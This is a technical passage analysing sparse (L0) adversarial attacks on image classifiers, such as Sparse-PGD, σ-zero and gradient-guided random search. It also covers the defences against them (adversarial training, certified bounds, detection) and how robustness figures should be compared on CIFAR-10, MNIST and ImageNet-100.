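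If an attack can change three pixels and chooses them by these single-pixel effects, it blackens the whole top row. The three effects add up to 2.4, but the top row's output stops at 0, so the margin falls only to 0.2 and the label stays "light". Blackening two top-row pixels and one of the pixels with an effect of 0.6 would have lowered the margin to −0.4.

The attack can't get from the first set of pixels to the second. The top row no longer affects the margin, so the next step darkens only the bottom row, say by 0.2 per pixel. Six pixels now differ from the original, and the attack has to undo the three smallest changes, which are the ones it just made. This restores the image from before the step, and every further step of this size has the same result.

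PGD0, an L0 version of projected gradient descent from 2019, alternates between steps and cutbacks of this kind.

### Choosing pixels and values separately

Zhong and Liu's attack, Sparse-PGD, represents the perturbation as a pixel-by-pixel product, δ = p ⊙ m. Here p contains a proposed change for every pixel in the image, and the mask m is 1 for the pixels the attack changes (at most ε) and 0 for the rest.

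The values are easy to optimize because each one only has to stay between black and white. The mask is harder because each entry must be either 0 or 1, so it can't be changed gradually. Sparse-PGD therefore gives each pixel a continuous mask number and derives the mask from these numbers. Each round has five steps.

1. Apply the current values and mask to the image, and calculate the gradient of the network's error.
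2. Move the values a fixed distance in the direction that raises the error.
3. Move the mask numbers along their own gradient.
4. Set the mask to 1 for the ε pixels with the largest mask numbers, and to 0 for all others.
5. If the attack has not succeeded and the mask has stayed the same for three rounds, replace the mask numbers with random ones.

Suppose the top-row pixels in the example have mask numbers 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the bottom-row pixels have 0.2, 0 and −0.2, so the mask selects the top row. The top row's gradient is zero, so its mask numbers don't change while the bottom row's rise. Once the fourth pixel's number passes 0.3, the fourth pixel replaces the third in the mask. If its proposed value is black, the margin falls to −0.4 and the attack succeeds. Small gains add up in the mask numbers, whereas PGD0 erases such gains after every step.

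The second step has two versions. One updates only the values of the selected pixels, and the other updates those of all pixels. Updating all pixels explores more widely, but each version is stronger on some networks.

Zhong and Liu measured the effect of each part of the attack on a CIFAR-10 network trained against L1 attacks, which limit the total size of the changes. With a budget of 20 pixels, the network's robust accuracy was 49.4% under PGD0 without restarts. Splitting the perturbation into values and a mask weakened the attack, raising robust accuracy to 58.0%. Making the mask continuous lowered it to 33.9%, and adding random restarts lowered it to 18.1%.

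Sparse-AutoAttack, their standard test, runs both versions of Sparse-PGD and then the random search of Croce and colleagues, with 10,000 iterations each. An image counts as robust only if all three attacks fail. The random search swaps a few pixels at a time and keeps a swap only if it brings the network closer to an error. It doesn't use gradients, so misleading gradients can't affect it.

### Training with Sparse-PGD

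Zhong and Liu used Sparse-PGD in two kinds of training. sAT is ordinary adversarial training, which minimizes the network's error on attacked images. sTRADES is based on TRADES, a variant that minimizes error on unmodified images and also penalizes the network when an attack changes its predictions.

Both methods run the attack for 20 steps on each batch. Random search would be too slow for this because it needs hundreds or thousands of tries to find good pixels. When Zhong and Liu trained a network with only 20 steps of random search, it gained almost no robustness.

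The attack's pixel budget during training strongly affects robustness. In a test with 20 pixels, sTRADES reached a robust accuracy of 34.0% when trained with 20 pixels, 61.7% with 120, and 55.5% with 200. Choosing one of the two versions of Sparse-PGD at random for each batch helped almost as much. Using a single version throughout gave at most 41.5%.

The table shows robust accuracy under Sparse-AutoAttack on the full CIFAR-10 test set. The last four rows describe a separate network for each budget, so their accuracy on unmodified images varies.

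| Training | Accuracy on unmodified images | 10 pixels | 15 pixels | 20 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None against attacks | 93.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Against L∞ (four networks) | 84.6–92.4% | 22.6–25.0% | 11.3–13.0% | 5.3–6.7% |
| Against L2 (four networks) | 89.8–95.2% | 30.6–43.8% | 13.8–25.5% | 4.9–14.1% |
| Against L1 (two networks) | 76.2–80.7% | 43.2–45.9% | 28.0–29.0% | 16.8–16.9% |
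| PGD0, ordinary training | 77.5–85.8% | 15.1% | 5.6% | 2.4% |
| PGD0 with TRADES | 90.0–90.6% | 13.9% | 7.1% | 4.5% |
| sAT | 80.9–86.4% | 57.4% | 37.6% | 36.2% |
| sTRADES | 89.8–90.3% | 71.6% | 63.7% | 61.7% |

Against attacks on 20 pixels, sTRADES is far more robust than every network trained against another kind of attack. Of those other networks, the ones trained against L1 attacks do best. Zhong and Liu suggest that this is because L1 attacks also tend to concentrate on relatively few pixels. sTRADES labels 89.8% of the unmodified images correctly, only four percentage points fewer than the undefended network.

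The results for sAT fall by almost 20 points between 10 and 15 pixels, but by less than two between 15 and 20. Zhong and Liu found sAT relatively unstable to train, so the uneven drop may be due more to differences between the three networks than to the pixel budget.

They also tested ImageNet-100, a selection of 100 ImageNet classes, with a budget of 200 pixels and 500 test images. An undefended network had 0% robust accuracy, a network trained with PGD0 had 1.8%, and one trained with sAT had 61.2%. The sAT network was also the most accurate on unmodified images, at 86.2% compared with 83.0% for the undefended one.

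### When the attack fails instead of the network

A network can seem robust because the attack used to test it is weak. The next table shows how much the results for four CIFAR-10 networks depend on the attack, again with 20 pixels.

| Network | PGD0 | Sparse-PGD (stronger version) | Random search | Sparse-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against L2 | 17.2% | 5.8% | 10.5% | 4.9% |
| PGD0 with TRADES | 61.1% | 27.3% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
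| sAT | 78.0% | 75.3% | 36.2% | 36.2% |
| sTRADES | 86.1% | 81.7% | 61.8% | 61.7% |

A network trained with PGD0 has a robust accuracy of 61.1% when tested only with PGD0, but 4.5% under the full test. The 61.1% figure is almost the same as the full-test result for sTRADES. For sAT, testing with the gradient attacks alone would give about 75%, more than twice the result with random search.

In both cases, the network has learned to resist the attack it trained on without becoming equally resistant to others. Zhong and Liu call this gradient masking, meaning that the gradients no longer lead to the changes that would fool the network. Random search still finds many of these changes, so it accounts for nearly the whole result of the full test for sAT and sTRADES. Zhong and Liu report that its success rate was still rising after 10,000 iterations, so simply running it longer would lower these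 two figures.

### Patches within the same budget

Another experiment by Zhong and Liu lowers the figure for sTRADES much further. They adapted Sparse-PGD and the random search to change square patches, and tested the patch attacks on networks trained against scattered-pixel attacks. Two 3-by-3 patches contain at most 18 pixels, so every such attack is also allowed under a 20-pixel budget. Two 10-by-10 patches likewise fit within the 200-pixel budget for ImageNet-100.

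| Network | Budget | Scattered pixels | Two patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| sTRADES, CIFAR-10 | 20 pixels | 61.7% | 46.7% |
| sAT, ImageNet-100 | 200 pixels | 61.2% | 10.0% |

Accuracy on unmodified images is the same in both experiments (89.8% for sTRADES and 86.2% for sAT on ImageNet-100), so the networks appear to be the same. If so, the true robust accuracy is at most 46.7% for sTRADES at 20 pixels and at most 10.0% for sAT at 200 pixels.

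Zhong and Liu present the patch results as evidence that networks perform poorly against kinds of attack not used in training. That is a fair reading, but the L0 budget allows these patches, so the results also show that the attacks on scattered pixels missed many successful changes. Patches are probably easier to find because there are far fewer of them. A CIFAR-10 image has about 400,000 pairs of positions for two 3-by-3 patches, and more than 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 separate pixels.

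Training a network on adversarial patches makes it more robust to them. A network trained on 3-by-3 patches had a robust accuracy of 72.3% in the same CIFAR-10 test, and one trained on 10-by-10 patches had 35.8% on ImageNet-100.

### Why one-step training fails

Training sTRADES on CIFAR-10 takes about five and a half hours on one graphics card, mostly because each batch requires 20 attack steps. For L∞ attacks, one step is often enough. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, found that one-step training doesn't work for L0 attacks. With one step, robust accuracy at 20 pixels fell from 36.2% to 0.0% for sAT and from 61.7% to 31.0% for sTRADES.

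The sAT network had learned to handle only the one-step attack, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. One such network correctly labelled 77.5% of unmodified images but 90.4% of images altered by the one-step attack, possibly because the attack uses the true label to calculate its changes, so the network can learn to infer the label from them.

In L∞ training, this failure usually occurs because the one-step attack changes pixels by the wrong amount. Zhong and colleagues tested whether the same was true for L0 by shrinking the changes in stages. The network's accuracy never fell below 69.1% in this test, although Sparse-AutoAttack could fool it on every image. They conclude that the one-step attack chooses the wrong pixels, which adjusting the size of the changes can't fix. A larger training budget helped somewhat because it covered more pixels, but it made training unstable and lowered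 accuracy on unmodified images.

### Why L0 makes the loss rougher

The same work points to a second difficulty. Training adjusts the network's weights a little at a time, which works best if a small adjustment changes the loss and its gradient only slightly. In adversarial training, the loss depends on the worst attack, and a small adjustment can change which attack is worst.

The small network shows this with a budget of two pixels. Blackening pixels 1 and 4 is exactly as damaging as blackening pixels 1 and 5. A tiny change in the weights can make either pair more damaging, so the training image can switch abruptly between one with a black fourth pixel and one with a black fifth pixel.

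Zhong and colleagues prove a bound on the size of such jumps. If the weights change from θ₁ to θ₂, and δ₁ and δ₂ are the worst attacks before and after, then the gradient of the loss changes by at most

A‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + B, where B = c‖δ₁ − δ₂‖ + 4L.

The constants A, c and L describe how smoothly the network's scores vary. A tiny change in the weights makes the first term tiny, but B can remain large if the two attacks are far apart.

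Two permitted attacks can be much farther apart under L0 than under L1, L2 or L∞. With the usual training budgets for CIFAR-10, the largest possible Euclidean distance between them is about 27 for L0 (120 pixels), 7 for L1, 3.5 for L∞ and 1 for L2.

They also measured how sharply the loss curves around the trained weights, and found the loss much rougher for L0 than for the other three. This held even when the L0 attack could change only one pixel. The distance between attacks can't fully explain that result, since two one-pixel attacks are at most about 2.4 apart, which is less than for L∞ or L1. The four networks also came from different training methods, and only the L0 network had overfitted, so overfitting may have caused some of the roughness rather than resulted from it.

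### Training with a smoother loss

Zhong and colleagues smooth the loss in two ways. One is to use soft labels. Instead of telling the network that an image is certainly a cat, training might use 80% cat and 20% spread over other classes, based on the network's own predictions. The other is to mix the loss on unmodified images with the loss on attacked ones:

(1 − α) · (loss on x) + α · (largest loss on x + δ).

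A smaller α reduces the jumps, because the loss on unmodified images does not depend on any attack, but it also weakens the training for robustness. TRADES already combines both ideas, which may explain why one-step sTRADES did not fail completely.

Soft labels helped more than mixing the two losses. With one-step training, mixing alone gave a robust accuracy of 2.6%, while adding soft labels to sAT raised it from 0.0% to 29.3%. The best combination, which Zhong and colleagues call Fast-LS-l₀, used sTRADES, soft labels averaged over the network's past predictions, and random noise on the training images. The table compares it with 20-step training on CIFAR-10.

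| Training | Time | Accuracy on unmodified images | Robust accuracy at 20 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| sAT, 20 steps | 5 h 16 min | 84.5% | 36.2% |
| sTRADES, 20 steps | 5 h 30 min | 89.8% | 61.7% |
| sTRADES, 20 steps, with soft labels and noise | 5 h 22 min | 82.2% | 65.5% |
| Fast-LS-l₀, one step | 50 min | 82.5% | 63.0% |

The one-step method has slightly higher robust accuracy than the original sTRADES and trains in less than a sixth of the time, but its accuracy on unmodified images is about seven percentage points lower. Adding soft labels and noise to 20-step training raises robust accuracy by almost four points, but lowers accuracy on unmodified images about as much as the one-step method does.

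On ImageNet-100 with 200 pixels, the one-step method had a robust accuracy of 72.4%, compared with 75.8% for 20-step sTRADES. It cut the training time from 359 hours to 44.

Gradient attacks also work better on the one-step network. Sparse-PGD alone lowered its accuracy to 67.2%, about four points above the full test's 63.0%, whereas the gap for the original sTRADES was 20 points. The 63.0% figure therefore depends less on whether random search had enough time. But Zhong and colleagues leave patch attacks to future work, so the figure could still fall as sharply as the earlier ones did.

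### σ-zero

The attacks in Sparse-AutoAttack look for any successful change within a fixed budget. σ-zero, by Cinà and colleagues, instead looks for the smallest number of changed values that fools the network. It needs a version of the L0 distance that has a useful gradient, because the true count stays constant until a change reaches exactly zero. For a perturbation with values δᵢ, it uses

the sum over i of δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001.

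A change of 0.5 contributes 0.996 to this sum, almost a full count of 1. A change of 0.01 contributes only 0.09, so gradient descent can remove it gradually. While the network still gives the right label, the attack mainly optimizes for a wrong one. Once the label is wrong, the attack optimizes for fewer changed values.

Gradient descent rarely makes a change exactly zero, so σ-zero also deletes all changes below a threshold after each step. It raises the threshold when the current image fools the network and lowers it when it doesn't. Cinà and colleagues found that, on one CIFAR-10 network, the full attack changed a median of 32 of the 3,072 channel values, compared with 3,070 without the deletion step.

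They also compared σ-zero with attacks that have a fixed budget, by discarding any result that exceeded the budget. Each attack ran for 1,000 steps, except random search, which ran for 2,000. σ-zero had the highest success rate in 17 of 18 comparisons. For example, on one network trained against L∞ attacks, with a budget of 24 changed values, σ-zero succeeded on 77.1% of the images, random search on 72.5%, and Sparse-PGD on 66.4%.

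These budgets count colour channels separately. When the budget counts whole pixels, σ-zero is much less effective on CIFAR-10. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, a 2026 paper on L0 attacks, tested σ-zero with a budget of 20 pixels and reported robust accuracies of 78.4% for sAT and 85.8% for sTRADES. σ-zero minimizes the number of changed channel values rather than pixels, and it relies on gradients, which mislead attacks on these two networks. It did much better on ImageNet with 50 pixels, where it matched the strongest attack on two of the five networks.

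### A search guided by gradients

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) also introduces an attack, Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), which combines Sparse-PGD with random search. Like random search, GRS swaps some of the changed pixels for others and keeps the swap only if it brings the network closer to an error. But it uses the gradient to suggest which pixels to swap and whether to set each colour channel of a new pixel to its minimum or maximum value.

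The rule for keeping a swap matters most. Suppose an attack can change 20 of 1,024 pixels, 50 of the pixels are helpful, and the attack must change 10 helpful ones at once to succeed. If the gradient doesn't indicate which pixels are helpful, an attack that accepts every step succeeds at most about once in 70 million steps, while one that keeps only improvements needs about 300 steps. When the same work made GRS accept every swap, the robust accuracy of sTRADES against it rose from 58.0% to 87.2%.

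Sparse-PGD does so badly on sAT and sTRADES because the measured effects of adding a pixel were negatively correlated with the predicted effects, so the pixels the gradient ranked highest tended to be worse than average. GRS reduces this problem by relying only loosely on the gradient's ranking. It also doesn't try the same pixel again until it has accepted another swap.

The table gives robust accuracy on 2,000 CIFAR-10 test images when attacks can change up to 20 pixels. In the last column, an image counts as robust only if every attack failed.

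| Network | Sparse-AutoAttack | GRS | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| sAT | 35.2% | 34.8% | 31.9% |
| sTRADES | 61.3% | 58.0% | 56.3% |

On sTRADES, GRS broke 100 images that Sparse-AutoAttack missed and missed 33 that Sparse-AutoAttack broke, a difference too large to be chance. On sAT, the two were about equally strong but broke different images. GRS needs less than half as much computation as a full run of Sparse-AutoAttack. On one network trained against L2 attacks, GRS was weaker, leaving 6.4% of the images unbroken, compared with 4.7% for Sparse-AutoAttack.

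It is still unclear why GRS outperforms random search on sTRADES, since no measurement of single swaps favoured the gradient there. The combined figure of 56.3% is well above the 46.7% that remained after the patch attack, so even the newest search for scattered pixels probably misses many successful changes.

### Detecting attacked images

*USAD* (2026) describes another defence, a statistical test that tries to detect adversarial examples instead of resisting them. In experiments with Sparse-PGD at 10, 20, 50 and 100 pixels, the test detected the attack almost every time while keeping false alarms at the intended rate. A high detection rate against one attack is also only empirical evidence, because an attacker who knows about the test could search for changes that fool both the classifier and the detector.

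## Training a network so that its bound can be proved

Certified training computes the loss from a provable worst case instead of from the changes that an attack finds. A verifier's bounds are often too loose to prove much about an existing network, but training can adjust the weights to tighten them. On MNIST, this has increased the number of images for which robustness is proved. In the one close before-and-after comparison, it hardly changed the number of images on which attacks failed.

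### A loss that covers every permitted change

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, turned to provable defences after breaking two published defences against patches. On ImageNet, the accuracy of these two defences under attack fell from about 70% and 50% to around 10% once the attack took the defence into account.

For each rival class y, let m_y be a proven lower bound on the true class's score minus y's score, valid for every permitted change to the image. Chiang and colleagues put these bounds into the usual classification loss, cross-entropy, in place of the margins on a single image:

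certified loss = ln(1 + the sum over all rivals y of e^(−m_y)).

No permitted change can push a margin below its bound, so

loss on an attacked image ≤ largest loss on any permitted image ≤ certified loss.

Adversarial training lowers the left-hand quantity, and certified training lowers the right-hand one. If the certified loss on an image is below ln 2 (about 0.69), the terms e^(−m_y) add up to less than 1, so every m_y is positive and the image has a certificate.

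### Interval bounds on the six-pixel image

Chiang and colleagues calculate m_y by interval bound propagation, which tracks the lowest and highest values each neuron can take. For a budget of k pixels, the calculation has four steps.

1. For each neuron in the first layer, take its value on the original image. Subtract the sum of its k largest weights (ignoring their signs) for the low end of the interval, and add it for the high end.
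2. Apply ReLU to both ends.
3. In each later layer, combine the ends of the previous intervals that give the lowest and highest results.
4. Use the lowest possible margin over each rival as m_y.

In the small network from the section on verifiers, the neurons for the top and bottom rows output 1.4 and 0.7, and the margin of "light" over "dark" is the sum of the outputs minus 0.5. Every pixel has a weight of 1. With a budget of one pixel, the lowest values are therefore 0.4 and −0.3. ReLU raises the second to 0, so the bound on the margin is 0.4 + 0 − 0.5 = −0.1.

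The bound fails to certify even one changed pixel, although the network withstands any two. Changing one pixel can lower the margin only to 0.7. A small part of the gap between this margin and the bound arises because the formula allows every pixel to change by 1, while the brightest pixel can lose only 0.9. Most of the gap arises because the intervals apply the change to both neurons, although each pixel lies in only one row and so affects only one neuron.

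The original classifier, which compares the total brightness with 2.2, is equally robust. Its margin is a single sum, equal to 1.9, so the one-pixel bound is 0.9 and the image is certified. The certified loss is 0.74 for the two-neuron network and 0.34 for the sum. Under a perfect one-pixel attack, the losses would be much closer, at 0.40 and 0.31. Certified training therefore strongly favours the sum, mainly because its robustness is easier to prove.

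Training on such loose bounds is unstable, so Chiang and colleagues start with no permitted change to the input and gradually increase it to the full amount. They also directly bound the margin between the true class's score and each other class's score, because subtracting the other class's highest possible score from the true class's lowest can combine two extremes that never occur for the same input.

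One pass through the network covers every possible set of k pixels, but the certificates against square patches need a separate pass for every patch position.

### Results against scattered pixels

Chiang and colleagues call their L0 experiments preliminary. They trained a separate network for each budget and compared the results with Levine and Feizi's best ablation classifiers. The convolutional networks in the table have first-layer filters of 3 by 3 pixels for MNIST and 13 by 13 for CIFAR-10.

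| Dataset | Budget | Fully connected, accuracy | Fully connected, certified | Convolutional, certified | Ablation, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 98.4% | 96.0% | 88.3% | 90.3% |
| MNIST | 4 | 97.8% | 90.8% | 75.9% | 79.1% |
| MNIST | 10 | 95.2% | 86.8% | not reported | 29.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 48.4% | 40.0% | 29.7% | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 42.2% | 31.2% | 19.6% | 61.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 37.0% | 25.6% | 15.3% | 45.0% (doubtful) |

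On MNIST, a fully connected network with one hidden layer of 255 neurons has higher certified accuracy than ablation at every budget tested. Its certified accuracy at 10 pixels is 86.8%, so its median certified robustness is at least 10. Voting has since reached a median of 12, and the reported median for Box-NN is 13. Chiang and colleagues did not test budgets above 10 pixels, so their network's median could be higher than either.

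The 86.8% figure needs an independent check. Deng and colleagues tested five L0-trained MNIST networks, and with a budget of only six pixels, known attacks broke at least 32 of 100 images on each. This does not contradict the 86.8%, because their networks are different and probably had smaller training budgets. But Chiang and colleagues report no attacks on their own L0-trained networks, and a successful attack within the budget would expose an error in the code.

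On CIFAR-10, ablation is far ahead, although one of its figures, 45.0% of images certified against 10 changed pixels, cannot be right. The classifier's 78.3% accuracy on unmodified images shows that it is the one that keeps 75 pixels, and that classifier can certify images against at most 9 changed pixels. The two methods may also count changes in different units. The interval formula adds up the k largest weights, and a colour pixel has three weights, one per channel. If the code follows the formula, a budget of 10 covers 10 channel values and guarantees only three whole pixels, so ablation's lead is larger than the figures suggest.

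Convolutional networks do worse than fully connected ones because each early neuron depends on only a small window of the input, which also loosens FocusBranch's bounds. Four changed pixels can affect at most 36 of the 3-by-3 windows in the first layer, but the interval bound allows for all four changes in every window at once. If the attacker can change nine or more pixels of a greyscale image, the bound is as loose as if they could change every pixel. Chiang and colleagues enlarged the filters for CIFAR-10 to reduce this problem, but the fully connected network still had the higher certified accuracy.

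### Tighter bounds from auto_LiRPA

The linear bounds that verifiers use avoid much of this double counting because they apply the attacker's budget once, to an expression for the whole margin. For the two-neuron network with one changed pixel, they give the exact minimum of 0.7, while intervals give −0.1.

*Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) made these bounds practical for training. Its library, auto_LiRPA, derives the bounds automatically for many network designs, much as standard software derives gradients. The bounds are differentiable, so a training program can calculate how each weight affects them and adjust the weights to raise them. Xu and colleagues also found a way to compute the certified loss with less computation when there are many classes, which let them train on reduced versions of ImageNet.

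The auto_LiRPA library's more modest L0 option combines Chiang and colleagues' intervals with the tighter backward bounds. The documentation page *Examples* demonstrates it on a three-layer fully connected network with a budget of 1.

Deng and colleagues followed this set-up and state, without giving a reason, that it applies only to fully connected networks. Chiang and colleagues trained convolutional networks on interval bounds, so the restriction is not inherent to the method and may come from the software. Even without the restriction, small windows would make the bounds loose and the training less effective.

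As described earlier, the library's L0 code assumes that inputs lie between 0 and 1. This fault would make the certified loss too low when training a network with standardized inputs. It could not invalidate Deng and colleagues' proofs, because their verifier, FocusBranch, computes its own bounds.

### One network before and after L0 training

Deng and colleagues trained five MNIST networks in this way. One of them, afc5, started from the existing network bfc1, which they also tested. Both have 1,000 neurons, so comparing them shows what L0 training changed. Each count in the table is out of the same 100 images.

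| Changed pixels | bfc1, proved robust | bfc1, no known attack | afc5, proved robust | afc5, no known attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 91 | 91 | 89 | 89 |
| 4 | 81 | 82 | 80 | 80 |
| 5 | 47 | 68 | 61 | 70 |
| 6 | 13 | 59 | 29 | 60 |

At five pixels, L0 training increased the number of proofs by 14 but the number of images without a known attack by only two. At six pixels, the increases were 16 and one. At three and four pixels, FocusBranch could already prove nearly every candidate for bfc1, which left little to gain, and the counts for afc5 are slightly lower.

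Other measurements also suggest that the bounds fit afc5 better. Proofs for afc5 took an average of 0.9 seconds at three pixels and 30 seconds at four, compared with 4.7 and 82 seconds for bfc1. In 88 of afc5's 89 proofs at three pixels, FocusBranch could begin with nodes that fix only some of the changed pixels and so settle many sets at once, compared with only 52 of 91 for bfc1. With the tighter bound, CoVerD proved 31 images robust at five pixels for afc5 and 9 for bfc1.

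It is less clear that afc5 is more robust than bfc1, because their ranges overlap. At five pixels, the true number of robust images lies between 47 and 68 for bfc1 and between 61 and 70 for afc5. A small training budget could explain why the attack results barely moved. If Deng and colleagues kept the documentation's budget of 1, training covered far smaller changes than the tests did. By comparison, sTRADES worked best with a training budget six times the test budget.

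The starting network, bfc1, had probably already been adversarially trained. Deng and colleagues do not say how it was trained, but they took it from the networks used to test CoVerD and note that some of those were trained against L∞ attacks. It appears to be the adversarially trained fully connected network that Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen tested, since both label 99 of the first 100 images correctly. The table therefore probably compares a network trained against small changes to every pixel with the same network after further training on an L0 bound. The difference in attack results might have been larger if the starting network had been undefended.

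This comparison covers one pair of networks, one training run and 100 images. The gains of 14 and 16 proofs are larger than the differences of three to six that Deng and colleagues saw when they repeated a run, but the gains of one or two images without a known attack could easily be chance. Another of their L0-trained networks, afc1, differs in size and origin but shows a similar contrast. At five pixels, it has fewer images without a known attack than bfc1 (57 compared with 68) but more proofs (52 compared with 47).

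### What theory proves about adversarial training

There are also theorems about adversarial training, but they concern average error. In *Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training for ℓ0-Bounded Adversarial Attacks*, Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2024) ask whether a classifier that withstands attacks on its training data will also withstand them on new data. They answer this for truncated linear classifiers, a simple family of two-label classifiers.

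A truncated linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight, discards the k largest and k smallest products, where k is the attacker's budget, and adds up the rest. The sign of the total gives the label. In this setting an input can take any value, so one change could move an ordinary weighted sum by any amount, and truncation limits that effect. With all weights equal to 1 and k = 1, the classifier discards the 0.9 and the 0.5 from the six-pixel image, and the total is 2.7. If an attacker sets the brightest pixel to −1,000, the classifier discards that value and the 0.8, and the total falls only to 2.4.

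The robust error at budget k is the probability that some change to at most k values makes the classifier mislabel a random input. Suppose that training finds the weights with the lowest robust error on n random examples with d values each. Then, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the robust error on new data exceeds that of the best classifier in the family by at most

c · √(d · ln(en[C(d, 2k) + C(d, 2)]/d) / n) + 5 · √(2 ln(8/δ) / n),

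where e is the base of natural logarithms and c is a constant that does not depend on the data. The result holds for any distribution of inputs.

The proof relies on counting the patterns of right and wrong answers that the family can produce on n attacked examples. If the number of patterns grows much more slowly than 2ⁿ, good results on a large training set are unlikely to be luck. Sorting and truncation make the patterns hard to count directly, so Delgosha and colleagues express the sign of a truncated sum in terms of finitely many ordinary weighted sums, for which the count is known. They treat the attack separately by studying how far it can move the truncated sum.

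For 784 pixels, 60,000 training images and five changes, the first term is about 0.86c, and the second is 0.07 at δ = 5%. If c were 1, the bound would allow the robust error to be 93 percentage points above the best possible, and reducing the first term to 0.05 would take about 20 million images. The theorem therefore shows that the robust error will get close to the best possible with enough data, but it gives no useful figure for a dataset the size of MNIST.

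The theorem also assumes a perfect attack on every training example and a perfect choice of weights, whereas methods such as sAT and sTRADES approximate both. It does not cover neural networks, including those in earlier work that had truncation in the first layer and were trained adversarially, with good experimental results.

Even a much stronger bound of this kind would not certify any individual image. If it proved that a classifier's robust error at five pixels is at most 10%, up to 1,000 of every 10,000 new images could still be vulnerable on average, and the theorem would not identify them. The probability 1 − δ refers to the random choice of training data, not to any particular test image. An attacker who can choose which image to alter could pick a vulnerable one every time, whereas a certificate for a given image holds no matter how the attacker chose that image.

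## Certified bounds and adversarial training on the same data

On CIFAR-10, the best voting classifier provably keeps the correct label on 41% of the test images when an attacker can change any 25 pixels. sTRADES, which is adversarially trained against sparse attacks, keeps the correct label on only 27% when the attacker changes a patch of 25 pixels. Voting is therefore more robust at this budget, and no better attack or proof can reverse that. Few other published figures establish which of two classifiers is more robust, because most comparisons pair one classifier's certified accuracy with another's accuracy under attack.

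### What a fair comparison needs

Two robustness figures are comparable only if they use the same dataset, budget and counting rule. Accuracy on unmodified images also matters, because robust accuracy cannot exceed it.

Abstentions should be counted the same way in both figures. Levine and Feizi count an attack as successful if it causes an abstention, which can happen even within the certified radius. The size of such an attack is therefore not strictly an upper bound on the number of changes needed to produce a wrong label.

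### Three causes of a gap

Suppose researchers publish a certified accuracy for classifier A and an attack result for classifier B, at the same budget and on the same images. The gap between the two figures is the sum of three amounts:

- the looseness of the certificate, which is A's true robust accuracy minus its certified accuracy
- the real difference, which is B's true robust accuracy minus A's
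- the weakness of the attack, which is B's accuracy under attack minus its true robust accuracy

Unlike looseness and weakness, the real difference can be negative, so it can cancel large values of either and leave a small gap. For example, Levine and Feizi observe that their median certificate of 8 pixels on MNIST is close to the 9 pixels that an attack needs against an undefended network. They take this as a sign that the certificate is tight, but the two numbers describe different classifiers. If the true medians were 25 pixels for the ablation classifier and 7 for the undefended network, the certificate would be 17 pixels too low, the attack would be 2 pixels too high, and the real difference would be −18, which still gives a gap of 1.

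When a certified bound and an accuracy under attack describe the same classifier, the gap between them comes only from the looseness of the bound and the weakness of the attack, because the true robustness is the same. Lee and colleagues measured the looseness alone by testing every two-pixel change to black-and-white MNIST images, and found it was about 15 percentage points.

The real difference in robustness between models A and B is hard to measure, but A is certainly more robust if its certified accuracy is higher than B's accuracy under attack.

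### The Pointwise attack on MNIST

Levine and Feizi attacked their ablation classifier with the Pointwise attack, which Schott and colleagues had published alongside their own defence. The attack uses only the classifier's answers, not its gradients. It adds random black and white pixels until the label is wrong, then restores the original pixels one at a time until it cannot restore any more while keeping the label wrong. The attack runs ten times on each image from different random starts, and the result with the fewest changed pixels counts.

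The table adds the largest certified medians from Hammoudeh and Lowd and from Pal and colleagues. A dash marks a missing figure.

| MNIST classifier | Accuracy on unmodified images | Median attack, pixels | Median certificate, pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended convolutional network | 99.1% | 9 | — |
| Undefended, pixels rounded to black or white | 98.5% | 11 | — |
| Nearest neighbour | 96.9% | 10 | — |
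| Adversarially trained against L∞ | 98.8% | 4 | — |
| Schott and colleagues' defence | 99.0% | 16.5 | — |
| The same defence, pixels rounded | 99.0% | 22 | — |
| Ablation, 45 visible pixels | 96.7% | 31 | 8 |
| Feature partition aggregation, run-off | 87.2% | — | 12 |
| Box-NN | — | — | 13 |

Only the ablation classifier has both a certified lower bound and an upper bound from an attack. Its true median robustness is between 9 and about 31 pixels. The true median for Schott and colleagues' defence is at most about 22, so the attack result alone does not establish that the ablation classifier is more robust.

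The comparisons with the undefended network and the network trained against L∞ are conclusive. On at least half of the images, an attacker must change 13 or more pixels to fool the partition. On half of the images, 9 changes are enough to fool the undefended network, and 4 are enough to fool the network trained against L∞. The partition's median robustness is therefore at least 4 pixels higher than the undefended network's and at least 9 pixels higher than the L∞-trained network's, but its error rate on unmodified images is over 11 percentage points higher than either network's.

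The 31-pixel result has two weaknesses. The smaller one is that Levine and Feizi attacked only 275 images, because attacking the ablation classifier takes so much computation. Each query requires the network to classify 10,000 erased copies of the image, so an attack with 1,000 queries would need ten million passes through the network for a single image.

The larger weakness is that the attack stops at a set of pixels from which it can't remove any single pixel and still fool the classifier, even though a much smaller set may exist. Levine and Feizi chose this attack because gradient attacks do not apply directly to a vote count, and because they could then compare their result with published ones. They checked its strength on an undefended network, where its median of 9 pixels is similar to the mean of 8.5 for Carlini and Wagner's gradient attack. This check provides little evidence of its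 strength against a vote.

Other attacks from that period miss many adversarial examples. CornerSearch, a 2019 attack that also works without gradients, left one L2-trained CIFAR-10 network with a robust accuracy of 30.4% at 20 pixels. Zhong and Liu's standard test, Sparse-AutoAttack, lowered the same network's robust accuracy to 4.9%.

### Between 9 and 31 pixels

Suppose the correct label has 90% of the votes and a single rival has the other 10%. To bring about a tie by changing fewer than 31 pixels, an attacker would have to move 40% of the votes to the rival with those changes.

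When each copy shows 45 pixels and the attacker changes 31 pixels of the image, about 85% of the copies show at least one changed pixel. To move 40% of the votes, the attacker must change the label on about 47% of these affected copies. The certificate allows for an attacker who changes the label on all of them.

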